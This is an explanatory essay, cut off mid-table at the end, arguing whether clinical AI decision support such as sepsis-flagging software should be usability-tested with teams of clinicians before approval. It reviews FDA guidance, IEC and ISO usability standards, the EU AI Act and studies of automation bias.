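# Should clinical AI be tested in realistic teams before it is approved?

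## Clinical decision support, approval and the argument for team testing

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations for diagnosis or treatment. Much of the newer software uses machine learning. A company usually needs official permission to sell such a product as a medical device, and to get it, the company tests, among other things, whether clinicians can use the product safely. Some people argue that those tests should involve several clinicians of different ranks working on the same patient, under social pressure similar to that on a real ward.

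Suppose an AI tool in a hospital's record system recommends a dose of a blood-thinning drug, and a nurse reads the dose out. The junior doctor thinks it is too high for a patient whose kidneys are failing, but the senior doctor has already agreed and moved on to the next bed. If the junior doctor keeps quiet, the patient receives a dose that one of the three people at the bedside thought was wrong. If the same junior doctor is instead tested alone at a screen, with the same patient and the same advice, the doctor rejects the dose and the tester records that the user caught the error.

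### Products on the market and what approval means

Two examples of this software assess a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared on 30 April 2026, continuously checks the electronic records of adult hospital patients. It displays the words "Sepsis Risk High" when its algorithm puts a patient at high risk of having sepsis or developing it within 24 hours. Healthcare Dive, a trade news outlet, lists Cleveland Clinic and MemorialCare in California among the device's users. Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, an older competitor, is used only after a clinician suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. It then computes a single risk score from up to 22 items in the patient's record. A third example, the Etiometry Platform, gives staff an additional reading of a patient's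 heart and circulation. FDA (2026) calls this class of software "adjunctive cardiovascular status indicators".

The effect of any of these products on patients depends on the staff who read the screen, and an alert helps only if somebody responds to it. Bayesian Health claims, in Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, that sepsis patients are 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians act on its alerts in time. The figure comes from a 2022 study that, according to Healthcare Dive, compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. Patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly may well differ in other ways (their illness may have been more obvious, or their ward less busy), so the 18% figure doesn't isolate the software's effect.

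Approval, in the loose sense, is any regulator's permission to put a device on the market. In the United States the exact term depends on the route. Makers of the riskiest devices need premarket approval. A De Novo request opens a new category for a device without a precedent, and FDA (2024) granted one for ImmunoScore. For a 510(k) clearance, the most common route, the maker only has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and Bayesian Health used ImmunoScore as its precedent. This comparison can be lenient. Bayesian Health's device flagged 185 of 233 septic hospital stays in time, or 79.4%. The lower end of the confidence interval was 74.2%, and the company's own target was for it to exceed 80%, but FDA (2026) cleared the device on "the totality of device performance". According to Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome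 data*, only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorised had links to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. Some decision support needs no FDA authorisation, because US law does not count it as a device.

In the European Union, the maker must put a CE mark on the device to declare that it meets the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, must first examine the evidence and issue a certificate. There is therefore no European counterpart to an FDA clearance letter.

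In Great Britain, the maker registers the device with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The device needs either a UKCA mark or a CE mark. For the UKCA mark, British "approved bodies" do the work of notified bodies. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The FDA, in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), distinguishes errors of commission, where the user follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where the user fails to act because no prompt came. The agency also says the bias grows when a decision is urgent, citing a 2004 aerospace conference paper.

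*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The trial is useful because all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the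 top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap between the two groups combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. It doesn't show how these doctors would have done unaided, but it does show that the advice affected their answers, regardless of training.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians 21 written cases each, with wrong AI advice in 11 of them. The participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six of the right ones. Yet they had rated the wrong advice as less trustworthy, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, before anyone told them it was wrong. So at least some of them seem to have had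 doubts and accepted the advice anyway. The 50% rate should not be assumed to hold on a ward, because the participants came from a paid online panel and nobody checked their credentials, and the tool was wrong more often than right, unlike any product on the market. But the gap between doubting advice and rejecting it matters for teams, and it appeared here in people who had no senior colleague to contradict.

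Seniority only partly protects against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. So in the invented case above, the senior doctor's agreement is some evidence that the dose is right, but a junior doctor would be unwise to treat it as an independent check.

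All of these are single-user tests, in which each clinician used the tool and decided alone. In a team test, two or more people with different roles handle the same case with the tool. Team tests therefore involve the authority gradient, the difference in rank that makes it hard for a junior person to challenge a senior one. They also involve speaking up, which means voicing a safety concern to someone who could act on it, often someone of higher rank.

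### The argument in five premises

The argument for requiring team tests runs as follows.

1. Present approval tests examine one user at a time.
2. Other people change what becomes of the AI's advice.
3. Single-user results do not reveal that change.
4. A team test can measure it well enough, at a bearable cost.
5. Monitoring after approval would find it too late or not at all.

Therefore approval should require a team test, at least for some products.

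Premise 1 is partly in dispute, because company practice can differ from the written rules. When FDA opened the category for sepsis software, it named overreliance on the device as a risk to health. It required a human factors assessment, a study of how people use the product, to show that "the intended user(s)" can use the device safely and interpret its results "in the intended use environment". That wording allows a company to test a nurse and two doctors together but doesn't require it. Bayesian Health had to meet the same condition. In the public summary that accompanies the FDA letter, the company describes its human factors test in two sentences, without giving the number of participants or saying whether they worked alone.

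Few people would deny premise 2 in its general form. The dispute is about the size and direction of the change when the advice comes from an AI. In the invented case, the team lets through an error that the junior doctor would have caught alone. In a slightly different case, the senior doctor would accept the dose when working alone, but a remark from the junior doctor would prompt a second look. A single-user test would then make the tool seem more dangerous than it is.

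Existing experiments hint at why colleagues might affect automation bias, but they don't settle whether colleagues would increase or reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias seems to vary with task, interface and accountability, and accountability is likely to change when colleagues are present. The same report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Contradicting a senior doctor also takes effort, though of a very different kind.

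A colleague's opinion is not necessarily a safeguard either. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Physicians did much worse when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the internal and emergency medicine physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong.

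Premise 3 claims more than premise 2, and it is disputed. It requires the effect of working in a team to differ from product to product in ways that a single-user test cannot predict. If teamwork raised every product's error rate by about the same amount, single-user results would still rank the products correctly, and a regulator could allow a margin for the team effect. There is little evidence either way, since most randomised studies of AI diagnostic support have used written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes.

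Premise 4 is probably the most contested of the five, and it makes two claims. The first is that clinicians in a staged encounter behave enough like those on a real ward for a regulator to rely on the results. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that conversations between physicians about patients are difficult to recreate. Supporters of team tests can cite this as a weakness of single-user experiments, but the same difficulty applies to staging those conversations in a team test. The second claim concerns money and time. A team test needs several clinicians to be free at once, and if the team is the unit being tested, ten teams of three provide ten observations rather than thirty.

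Premise 5 is also disputed. The FDA requires makers of sepsis software to keep measuring its performance after it goes on sale, and Bayesian Health's plan covers the accuracy of flags, measured per flag and per hospital stay. Accuracy is worth tracking because only 11.7% of flags in the company's validation study fell within the 24 hours surrounding the onset of sepsis, so staff will often have to decide that a flag does not call for treatment. But measuring accuracy would not reveal that a nurse disagreed with a colleague about a flag and kept quiet. The dispute is over whether some other form of monitoring could reveal this soon enough to matter.

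The conclusion also includes the words "at least for some products" because the case for team testing depends on who uses the product. In September 2026 FDA cleared MODI, an app that sends insulin dose adjustments directly to people with type 2 diabetes (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*). Testing that app with a nurse, a junior doctor and a senior doctor would make little sense. The argument is much stronger for a sepsis flag in a shared hospital record, where one clinician may see the flag first and another may have to decide what to do about it.

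## What usability standards require manufacturers to test

The main usability rules for medical devices allow a company to test a nurse and a doctor together but don't require it. So premise 1, that present approval tests examine one user at a time, is right only if it means that a company can satisfy the rules by testing every participant alone, not that it must do so. The word "representative" complicates this reading. The rules are an international standard, IEC 62366-1, and two FDA guidance documents, from 2016 and 2026. None of them deals specifically with AI, for which the FDA has a separate draft guidance.

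### The process in IEC 62366-1

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes technical standards with committees from its member countries. It published IEC 62366-1, the first part of *Medical devices* (2020), in 2015 and amended it in June 2020. The standard sets out a process called usability engineering, in which a manufacturer looks for mistakes that people could make with a device and tries to prevent them through design. If the manufacturer completes the process, the device is presumed to be acceptably safe to use unless objective evidence, such as from monitoring after sale, shows otherwise. The presumption still applies if the manufacturer skips anything the process allows it to skip.

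Suppose a ward nurse sees a sepsis flag in a patient's record and phones the doctor. The flag is wrong. The patient is breathless from heart failure, and the fluids that doctors often give for sepsis would make that worse. The nurse suspects heart failure but mentions only the flag. The doctor orders fluids over the phone, and the nurse sets up the drip without objecting.

Long before this, the software's manufacturer had to write a use specification, which describes the intended users and the environment they work in. The specification would probably treat nurses and doctors as separate user groups, because the IEC standard defines a user group by factors likely to influence how its members interact with the device, such as age, culture and expertise. A company could also define groups by rank, but nothing prompts it to.

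The company then identifies interface features that matter for safety, errors that users might make, and hazards. It uses these to describe hazard-related use scenarios, which are ways of using the device that could lead to harm. One obvious scenario is that the nurse overlooks the flag, and another is that the doctor treats a false flag without examining the patient. The company could also include a scenario in which the nurse doubts the flag and doesn't tell the doctor, since that could plainly lead to harm. IEC excludes scenarios that stem from a failure of the device itself, but it is hard to call a false flag a failure when false flags are part of such a product's normal performance. For anyone who wants team tests, this is the most promising step in the process, but it depends on someone at the company thinking of the scenario in which the nurse stays silent.

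Next, the company chooses which scenarios to include in the final test. Under the IEC amendment, it may include all of them, or select a subset based either on how severe the harm could be or on severity and other circumstances specific to the company and the device. It must record its reasons. The company could leave out the scenario with the silent nurse at this step, though that would be hard to justify on the basis of severity.

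While the design is still changing, the company runs formative evaluations, exploratory tests for weaknesses and unexpected errors. These can be quite informal. In one IEC example, clinically trained employees of the manufacturer stand in for nurses. A rehearsal with a nurse and a doctor would be fairly cheap at this stage, but the company decides whether to hold one.

The process ends with a summative evaluation, a test that should provide objective evidence that people can use the finished interface safely. The company has to show that the participants represent the intended users, define correct use for each scenario, and explain why the test environment and conditions adequately represent the real ones. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counts these among the new requirements of 2020. After the test, the company must identify every use error and difficulty, and find the root cause of any that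 could create a hazard.

If the company tests one participant at a time, the nurse passes by noticing the flag and informing a doctor. The doctor, who has the whole record open on a screen, sees the history of heart failure, withholds the fluids and also passes. The company can then file a passing result for a product that led to the wrong treatment with the same two people on the ward.

### The FDA's 2016 guidance

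The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that American manufacturers follow a similar process, but the guidance is not legally binding. A company identifies the critical tasks, which are the user tasks that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. It improves the design through formative evaluations and finishes with a human factors validation test, the counterpart of IEC's summative evaluation. In this test, participants who represent the real users should perform every critical task on the final version of the interface, in conditions realistic enough to represent actual use.

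Most validation tests simulate use, for instance with a manikin in place of the patient. The FDA wants the simulation to include anything in the surroundings that might affect how people use the device, such as dim lighting, multiple alarms, distractions and multi-tasking. In its description of use environments, the FDA says a room may be "busy with other people and activities", but it treats those people as a distraction and an obstacle to moving around, and does not suggest that they might have a view about the patient.

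The FDA's guidance says participants should use the device "as independently and naturally as possible". This advice does not rule out team tests, because the rest of the sentence makes clear that the FDA means independence from the test facilitator or moderator. Under this advice, a nurse and a doctor could talk to each other throughout a validation test, and the word "naturally" suggests letting them, since nurses and doctors talk on wards.

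In its advice on interviews, the FDA also notes that people may find it easier to discuss some issues individually than in a group. It doesn't apply this point to the validation test, where a participant's reluctance to speak in front of colleagues could be exactly what is worth observing.

Under the guidance, a validation test should generally have at least 15 participants, or at least 15 from each user population if the device has several distinct ones. Populations are distinct if they perform different tasks with the device or have characteristics that would probably affect how they use it. For the sepsis flag, that would normally mean 15 nurses and 15 doctors. Whether to include 15 junior and 15 senior doctors is a matter of judgement, and a company could reasonably decide not to if both groups do the same tasks at the screen.

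The number comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. Faulkner took 100 samples of each of several sizes and counted how many of the known problems each sample found. Samples of five people found 86% of the problems on average, but the worst found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%, and doubling the sample to 30 added about two percentage points to the average. So 15 is a sensible number of people for finding faults in an interface. But it is a count of individuals, and a company can reach it without testing any of them together. The guidance has no equivalent figure for teams.

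The FDA also doesn't want companies to use these tests to measure how often errors occur. The aim is to find the parts of the interface that cause trouble and fix them. IEC takes a similar position because there is no known validated technique for predicting how likely a person is to commit a use error. This weakens the reply to premise 3 that a regulator could simply allow a margin for the team effect. A human factors validation test isn't designed to produce an error rate, so the regulator would have no figure to add the margin to.

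Testing people alone is reasonable when the purpose is to find faults in an interface. If a nurse misreads a badly designed screen and the doctor beside her notices, the patient is safe but the fault is still there for the next nurse. The FDA asks companies to record "close calls", but it defines them as cases in which a user makes an error and that same user recovers in time. An observer who followed the definition closely could miss an error that a colleague caught. A team test would therefore be a poor replacement for single-user tests, and its supporters would do better to propose it as an addition.

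### When silence counts as a use error

The definition of a use error determines whether the nurse's silence would show up in the results. The FDA defines a use error as a user's action or inaction that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user didn't expect. The result must be one that did or could cause harm, and a device failure must not have been its only cause. A user is a person who operates or handles the device.

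The definition fits a doctor who opens the record, reads the false flag and orders fluids without examining the patient. The doctor is a user who skipped an examination that the manufacturer presumably expected, and who thought the fluids would help. The software was wrong, but it wasn't the only cause, because the doctor could have checked. The FDA also accepts that a task can involve more than pressing buttons, since its sample task list for a blood glucose meter ends with the user interpreting the value and deciding what to do next. A validation test can therefore count automation bias in one person, which is what most of the experiments on AI advice have measured. If the decision could cause serious harm, it is a critical task and belongs in the test.

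It is harder to say whether a doctor who orders the fluids over the phone, without opening the record, counts as a user, because this doctor hasn't operated or handled anything. The company may well have listed doctors among its intended users, but talking to the nurse isn't interacting with the device, so under the FDA's wording the doctor's mistake probably isn't a use error.

The nurse is a user, and she read the flag correctly and passed it on. Her silence about heart failure could be a lack of action that the manufacturer didn't expect, if the instructions told nurses to report their doubts. But the definition also requires a result that the user didn't expect, and she expected the fluids to do harm, which they did. Read literally, the definition leaves out a nurse who notices that the flag is wrong and keeps quiet, though it covers one who fails to notice. The FDA can hardly have intended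 this, and a reviewer might read the definition more broadly.

The international IEC standard also makes it hard to count the nurse's silence as a use error. According to a note in the standard, departing from the instructions is a use error only if the device then responds in a way that the manufacturer didn't intend or the user didn't expect. The sepsis software responds in the same way whether the nurse speaks or not. The standard's process also doesn't assess the risks from "abnormal use", which means deliberate acts and omissions that no reasonable interface design could control. The examples are things like recklessness and sabotage, so it would be harsh to include a nervous nurse. But she did keep quiet deliberately, so a company that didn't want to assess the risks from her silence could try to argue that it was abnormal use.

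The FDA's guidance would make it easier for a company to include her than IEC's standard would. IEC defines a task as one or more interactions with a medical device, while the FDA defines it as any action or set of actions that a user performs to achieve a specific goal. Telling a doctor that a flag looks wrong fits the FDA's definition. If the company lists this as a task and judges that failing to do it could cause serious harm, it becomes a critical task, and the FDA wants every critical task in the validation test. Testing this one would be difficult without a doctor, or at least someone playing a doctor, in the room.

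Suppose the company does all this and several nurses keep quiet. The FDA would then ask which part of the interface contributed. The company might answer that none did, because deference to doctors is a problem for hospitals to solve, and report the silence as a risk that remains after all practicable design changes. That would sometimes be fair, but in other cases a design change might help. The software could show the flag to the nurse and the doctor at the same time, or list the patient's heart failure next to the flag so the nurse could point to it.

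### What companies have to submit since 2026

The FDA doesn't see every validation test. On 29 May 2026 the agency finalised guidance on the human factors information that companies should include when they apply to market a device, and it has applied this guidance since 1 August. Two members of its human factors team explained it to manufacturers in July, and the transcript is in the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). The company works through up to four decision points:

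- **A.** Is this a change to an existing device, or a new device that reuses the interface of one of the company's own products? If so, the company goes to B, and otherwise to C.
- **B.** Does the change affect the interface, the users, the uses, the use environment, the training or the labelling? If not, the submission falls into Category 1. If so, the company goes to C.
- **C.** Does the new device involve critical tasks, or does the change add or affect any? If not, the submission falls into Category 2. If so, the company goes to D.
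- **D.** Given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing safeguards, should the company submit validation test data? If not, the submission falls into Category 2, and if so, into Category 3.

In Category 1 the company submits a conclusion and a short summary. In Category 2 it also explains in detail why it is not sending validation data. Only Category 3 requires a full report with validation test results.

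Decision point D is new. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) explains that under the 2022 draft, a company that answered yes at C went straight to Category 3. Now the company can argue at D that its device doesn't belong there. One of the FDA's examples is a new single-use blade for pricking a finger. It involves critical tasks, but the design is simple and similar products have been on the market for years, so the company needn't send test data. But an implanted drug pump whose control unit gets a colour touchscreen in place of a monochrome display needs a new test, because its interface is complex and has a history of use errors. The FDA's staff described D as the point with "the most discretion".

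A company with a sepsis flag would have to answer yes at C, since wrong decisions about sepsis can kill. At D it could argue that a display of three words is about as simple as an interface gets. The FDA could disagree, since Anthony Maiorana, one of the two presenters, said that users and surroundings can make a device complex, and that AI keeps changing what "complex" means. The argument probably wouldn't matter for sepsis software, because the FDA made a human factors assessment a condition for that whole category of device. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that companies must follow any device-specific requirements. The argument would be more useful to makers of decision support that has no such condition.

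Another example in the July presentation is more worrying for clinical AI. A company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut, without changing the screen. The FDA places this in Category 1, so the company only has to state that the change doesn't affect human factors and summarise its earlier evaluation. That makes sense if clinicians use the software in the same way however accurate it is. But even with the same screen, they might check a more accurate algorithm less often, and a junior doctor might find it harder to disagree with one that is nearly always right.

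The categories govern what a company submits and don't alter how it should test. Andrea Fiala, the other presenter, confirmed that a device in Category 1 is subject to the same standard of validation testing as a similar device in Category 3. Lenz still expects FDA reviewers to ask for test results, and thinks inspectors may look more closely at the records companies keep. D doesn't excuse anyone from testing, but it means that for some products nobody outside the company may look at the test before approval, which gives the company less reason to pay for an elaborate one.

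### Use environment and context of use

Both the FDA and IEC want test conditions that represent real use, so it matters whether those conditions include colleagues. In 2020 IEC added to its note on the term "use environment" that social attributes can also play a role, giving as examples "team versus individual, chaotic versus calm, stress level and length of shift". The first example is the difference between a team test and a single-user test. The addition doesn't mention organisational conditions as such, although the length of a shift is arguably one of them.

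The corresponding term in general usability work is "context of use", from ISO 9241-11, an International Organization for Standardization standard that covers all kinds of products and services. The standard, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified context of use. Usability is therefore an outcome of using a product, not a property of the product. By this definition, a claim that a sepsis flag is usable must specify who uses it and where, because the result could differ between a ward where nurses question doctors and one where they don't.

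The 1998 edition of the standard, ISO (1998), already listed "the physical and social environments" next to users, tasks and equipment. The 2018 edition, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2023, has a clause on the "social, cultural and organizational environment". A draft ISO standard on describing a context of use also has a heading for the roles and responsibilities of each user group, which would suit the nurse and the doctor better than anything in IEC's list of user attributes.

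ISO's term is broader than IEC's but constrains manufacturers less. ISO 9241-11 explains concepts and doesn't cover evaluation methods, so a company can't violate it by testing people individually. IEC mentions teams in a note, and notes in IEC standards provide information rather than set requirements. But this note explains the term "use environment", and the standard requires the company to explain why its test adequately represents the intended use environment.

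### Whether allowing a team test amounts to requiring one

A defender of the present rules could use this to argue that a new requirement would be redundant and that the existing rules need better enforcement instead. If the use environment includes whether people work in a team or alone, and the test must represent the use environment, then a company that tests ward software on isolated users hasn't followed the standard properly. The FDA's guidance also supports this argument. It recommends observing people at work with similar devices already on sale, and it tells companies to test in actual use where a simulation is inadequate. A test on a real ward would include the user's colleagues.

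The objection is partly right. The IEC standard requires the maker of a sepsis flag to explain why 30 people tested one by one represent a hospital ward, and an auditor could reject a weak explanation. But the standard requires only an explanation, which the company writes itself. The company could say that the nurse reads the flag alone and the doctor decides alone, that testing single users reveals interface faults more clearly, and that none of its chosen scenarios involves a conversation. These reasons are reasonable, and an auditor who accepted them would never find out about the nurse's silence.

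The amendment's history also counts against the stronger reading. IEC presented it as a correction of 22 issues, "making no fundamental changes" to the process. A committee that meant to make team tests compulsory is unlikely to have described its work that way or put the change in a note. The companion volume, IEC 62366-2, can't make them compulsory either, because it "contains no requirements", according to BSI, the British standards body.

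The FDA's documents require even less of companies, because they contain only recommendations. The agency can still influence testing informally. It encourages companies to submit a draft of the test protocol before they run the test, and a reviewer could then ask for a scenario with a nurse and a doctor. Whether that happens depends on the reviewer, so two companies with similar products could get different requests.

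So the rules permit team tests but don't require them, and premise 1 should be reworded to say that a company can obtain approval based on tests with one user at a time. This claim is weaker than the original but is enough for the argument to continue. It leaves open how many companies do test users together, which we can't learn from the rules or from public summaries as brief as Bayesian Health's.

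IEC may soon revisit the wording. IEC's catalogue gives *Amendment 1* (2020) a stability date of 2026, when the committee decides whether to confirm, replace, amend or withdraw the text. If the committee moved "team versus individual" from the note into the requirement on test environments, a company would at least have to address the difference in writing.

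## What regulators mean by human-AI team performance

In the IEC note that contrasts "team" with "individual", "team" means several people. But in regulators' documents on medical AI, a "human-AI team" usually means one clinician plus the software. A company can therefore follow advice to test the human-AI team with clinicians who never meet each other. Regulators have not accepted the case for testing with teams of several people, although someone skimming these documents could think they have.

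### Principle seven and the FDA's draft guidance

American, Canadian and British regulators adopted the phrase in October 2021, in ten joint principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The seventh principle, quoted here from the British regulator MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), covers models with a "human in the loop", meaning a person who sees the output and decides what to do about it. For these models, companies should assess how well the person and the software perform together, "rather than just the performance of the model in isolation".

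This was a sensible correction. Suppose a program marks 95% of the tumours in a set of scans but also marks so much healthy tissue that radiologists stop looking at the marks. The program would look excellent when tested alone, but it would do nothing for patients.

The principle reappears in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft of the agency's main guidance on applications to market AI devices. The FDA places devices on a range, from software that works largely by itself to aids that leave the decision to a clinician. For the first kind, a company may mostly need to show that the output matches the right answer. For aids, the focus may shift to what the FDA calls the "human-device team", and the company then checks whether the intended user does at least as well with the new device as "the operator alone or with another device".

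The FDA is comparing one person with the software to one person without it. For a sepsis flag, a company could make this comparison by showing that nurses who see the flag recognise sepsis sooner than nurses who don't, and that doctors who see it treat sepsis sooner. Neither result would show what happens when a nurse who doubts the flag phones a doctor who hasn't seen the record.

The FDA comes closer to that situation in an appendix on transparency, where it suggests that companies ask whether the people who interpret and apply the output will also operate the device. On many wards, different people will do these jobs. But the question is meant to help companies decide what information to display and to whom, and the FDA doesn't connect it to a test with both people present.

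Another part of the draft shows that the agency knows colleagues influence one another. The FDA recommends that clinicians labelling data to train or test a model each work "without knowledge of the other annotators' decisions", to keep the labels objective. That is good practice for finding out which scans show a tumour, but someone testing how a ward will use the software would also want to see how colleagues influence one another.

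### Whether the wording is likely to change

The FDA hadn't finalised the draft by 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the next twelve months. A year earlier, the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had placed it only on the B-list, which is for documents the agency publishes if it has the resources. Even the final version will contain recommendations rather than requirements.

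The principle has already changed. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators agree on common approaches, published its own version twenty days after the FDA's draft. Under principle seven of *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), companies assess the device in its intended setting and workflow and, where relevant, take account of interactions with clinicians, patients and carers. They also consider the potential for overreliance. This is broader than the 2021 text, and the FDA's web page on the principles, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, now refers readers to the IMDRF version. If the FDA quotes the newer text in its final guidance, a reviewer who wants a nurse and a doctor tested together will have better wording to cite, though a company could still reply that it had considered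 both by testing them separately.

More recent documents give little sign that regulators are moving towards the broader meaning. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) says that AI devices can significantly alter "interaction dynamics in healthcare settings". It lists six risks: overreliance, underreliance, disrupted workflow, fatigue from checking, information overload and loss of clinical knowledge. Only disrupted workflow clearly involves more than one person. IMDRF says its lists aren't exhaustive, so a company could add the risk that a junior doctor defers to a senior one who has accepted bad advice, but the draft doesn't prompt companies to do so.

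In August 2026 the FDA also asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes a passage from the discussion paper that describes "the clinician and device working together as a human-AI team", again with one clinician. Another passage mentions several clinicians, but as a panel whose consensus could serve as the standard for judging the software, not as its users. The FDA stresses in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it is weak evidence of what the agency will eventually ask for.

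### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in many sectors, approaches the matter through human oversight. It treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if a notified body has to examine the device, though the duties for these devices don't apply yet. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The system must enable the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

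- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 14 refers to "persons" in the plural, so it allows for several overseers. But one person could have every ability on this list, and the article doesn't address how overseers affect one another. In the blood-thinner case, the software lets the junior doctor reject the dose with a click, but the senior doctor's earlier agreement to the dose is an obstacle to doing so. A company could comply fully with Article 14 without addressing that obstacle.

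Hospitals have a related duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could reasonably conclude that a junior doctor doesn't have enough authority to be the overseer. That would settle who is responsible, but it wouldn't make it any easier for the junior doctor to speak up.

Article 14 requires more than one person only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. According to the law's preamble, it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two checks automatically.

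This rule sets a procedure for using the software but doesn't require anyone to test how two people behave together. Supporters of team tests can fairly cite it as evidence that EU lawmakers see a second person as a safeguard, but the word "separately" suggests that the lawmakers wanted to keep the two people from influencing each other. A hospital could adopt a similar procedure for dangerous drugs, and it might work well, but most decisions on a ward are made in conversation.

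### How a reader study works

For AI that helps clinicians interpret medical images, companies usually answer the FDA's question about the human-device team with a reader study. Three FDA statisticians explain in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (Chen, Lu and Simonetti, 2023) that when software assists a clinician, such a study often replaces a test of the software alone. The method matters because imaging accounts for so much of the market. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026).

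In a typical study, the company collects scans for which it knows the right answer, for instance from a later biopsy. Several clinicians, called readers, interpret every scan twice, once with the software and once without, and are not told the right answers. Some readers start with the software and others without it, and they usually wait some weeks between sessions so that they forget the scans. A study with 15 readers and 200 scans produces 6,000 readings.

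Statisticians calculate each reader's score with and without the software. The score is often the chance that the reader rates a randomly chosen scan with disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen scan without disease. They average the difference between the two scores across readers and calculate a confidence interval that allows for chance in the choice of both readers and scans. Since the same people read the same scans under both conditions, an easy batch of scans or an unusually good reader can't explain the difference.

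This is a strong design for the question it addresses, and considerably more informative than a test of the software alone. The readers work apart because if two of them discussed a scan, the company would no longer have two separate readings. The arrangement is also fairly realistic for radiology, because radiologists often read alone. It is less realistic for breast screening in much of Europe, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third reader or a meeting settles disagreements.

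The fit is poorer for software used on a ward, and companies that make it may not need to run this kind of study. For decision support that predicts how a patient will fare, the FDA's examples of suitable methods include following patients over time and checking whether the predicted risks match what happened to them. These methods test the software without a clinician, although the FDA allows others. So for software that flags sepsis, the human factors assessment may be the only part of the application that shows anyone using the product.

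### A model of two clinicians

A simple model with invented numbers shows what a single-user test leaves out. Two clinicians receive the same unsafe recommendation. Each forms a first opinion alone and accepts the advice with probability *p*. If they agree, the team does what they agreed on. If they disagree, the team follows the advice with probability *q*. This includes cases where the clinician with doubts doesn't mention them, so *q* rises when a junior doctor keeps quiet about doubts, as it does when a senior doctor argues persuasively for the advice.

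Both accept the advice at first with probability *p*², and exactly one accepts it with probability 2*p*(1−*p*). The probability that the pair ends up accepting it is therefore:

*p*² + 2*p*(1−*p*)*q*

If *p* is 0.17, both clinicians are wrong at first in 2.9% of cases, and they disagree in 28.2%. The result depends mostly on how they resolve those disagreements.

| *q* | How disagreements end | Pair accepts the unsafe advice |
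|---|---|---|
| 0 | The doubter always prevails | 2.9% |
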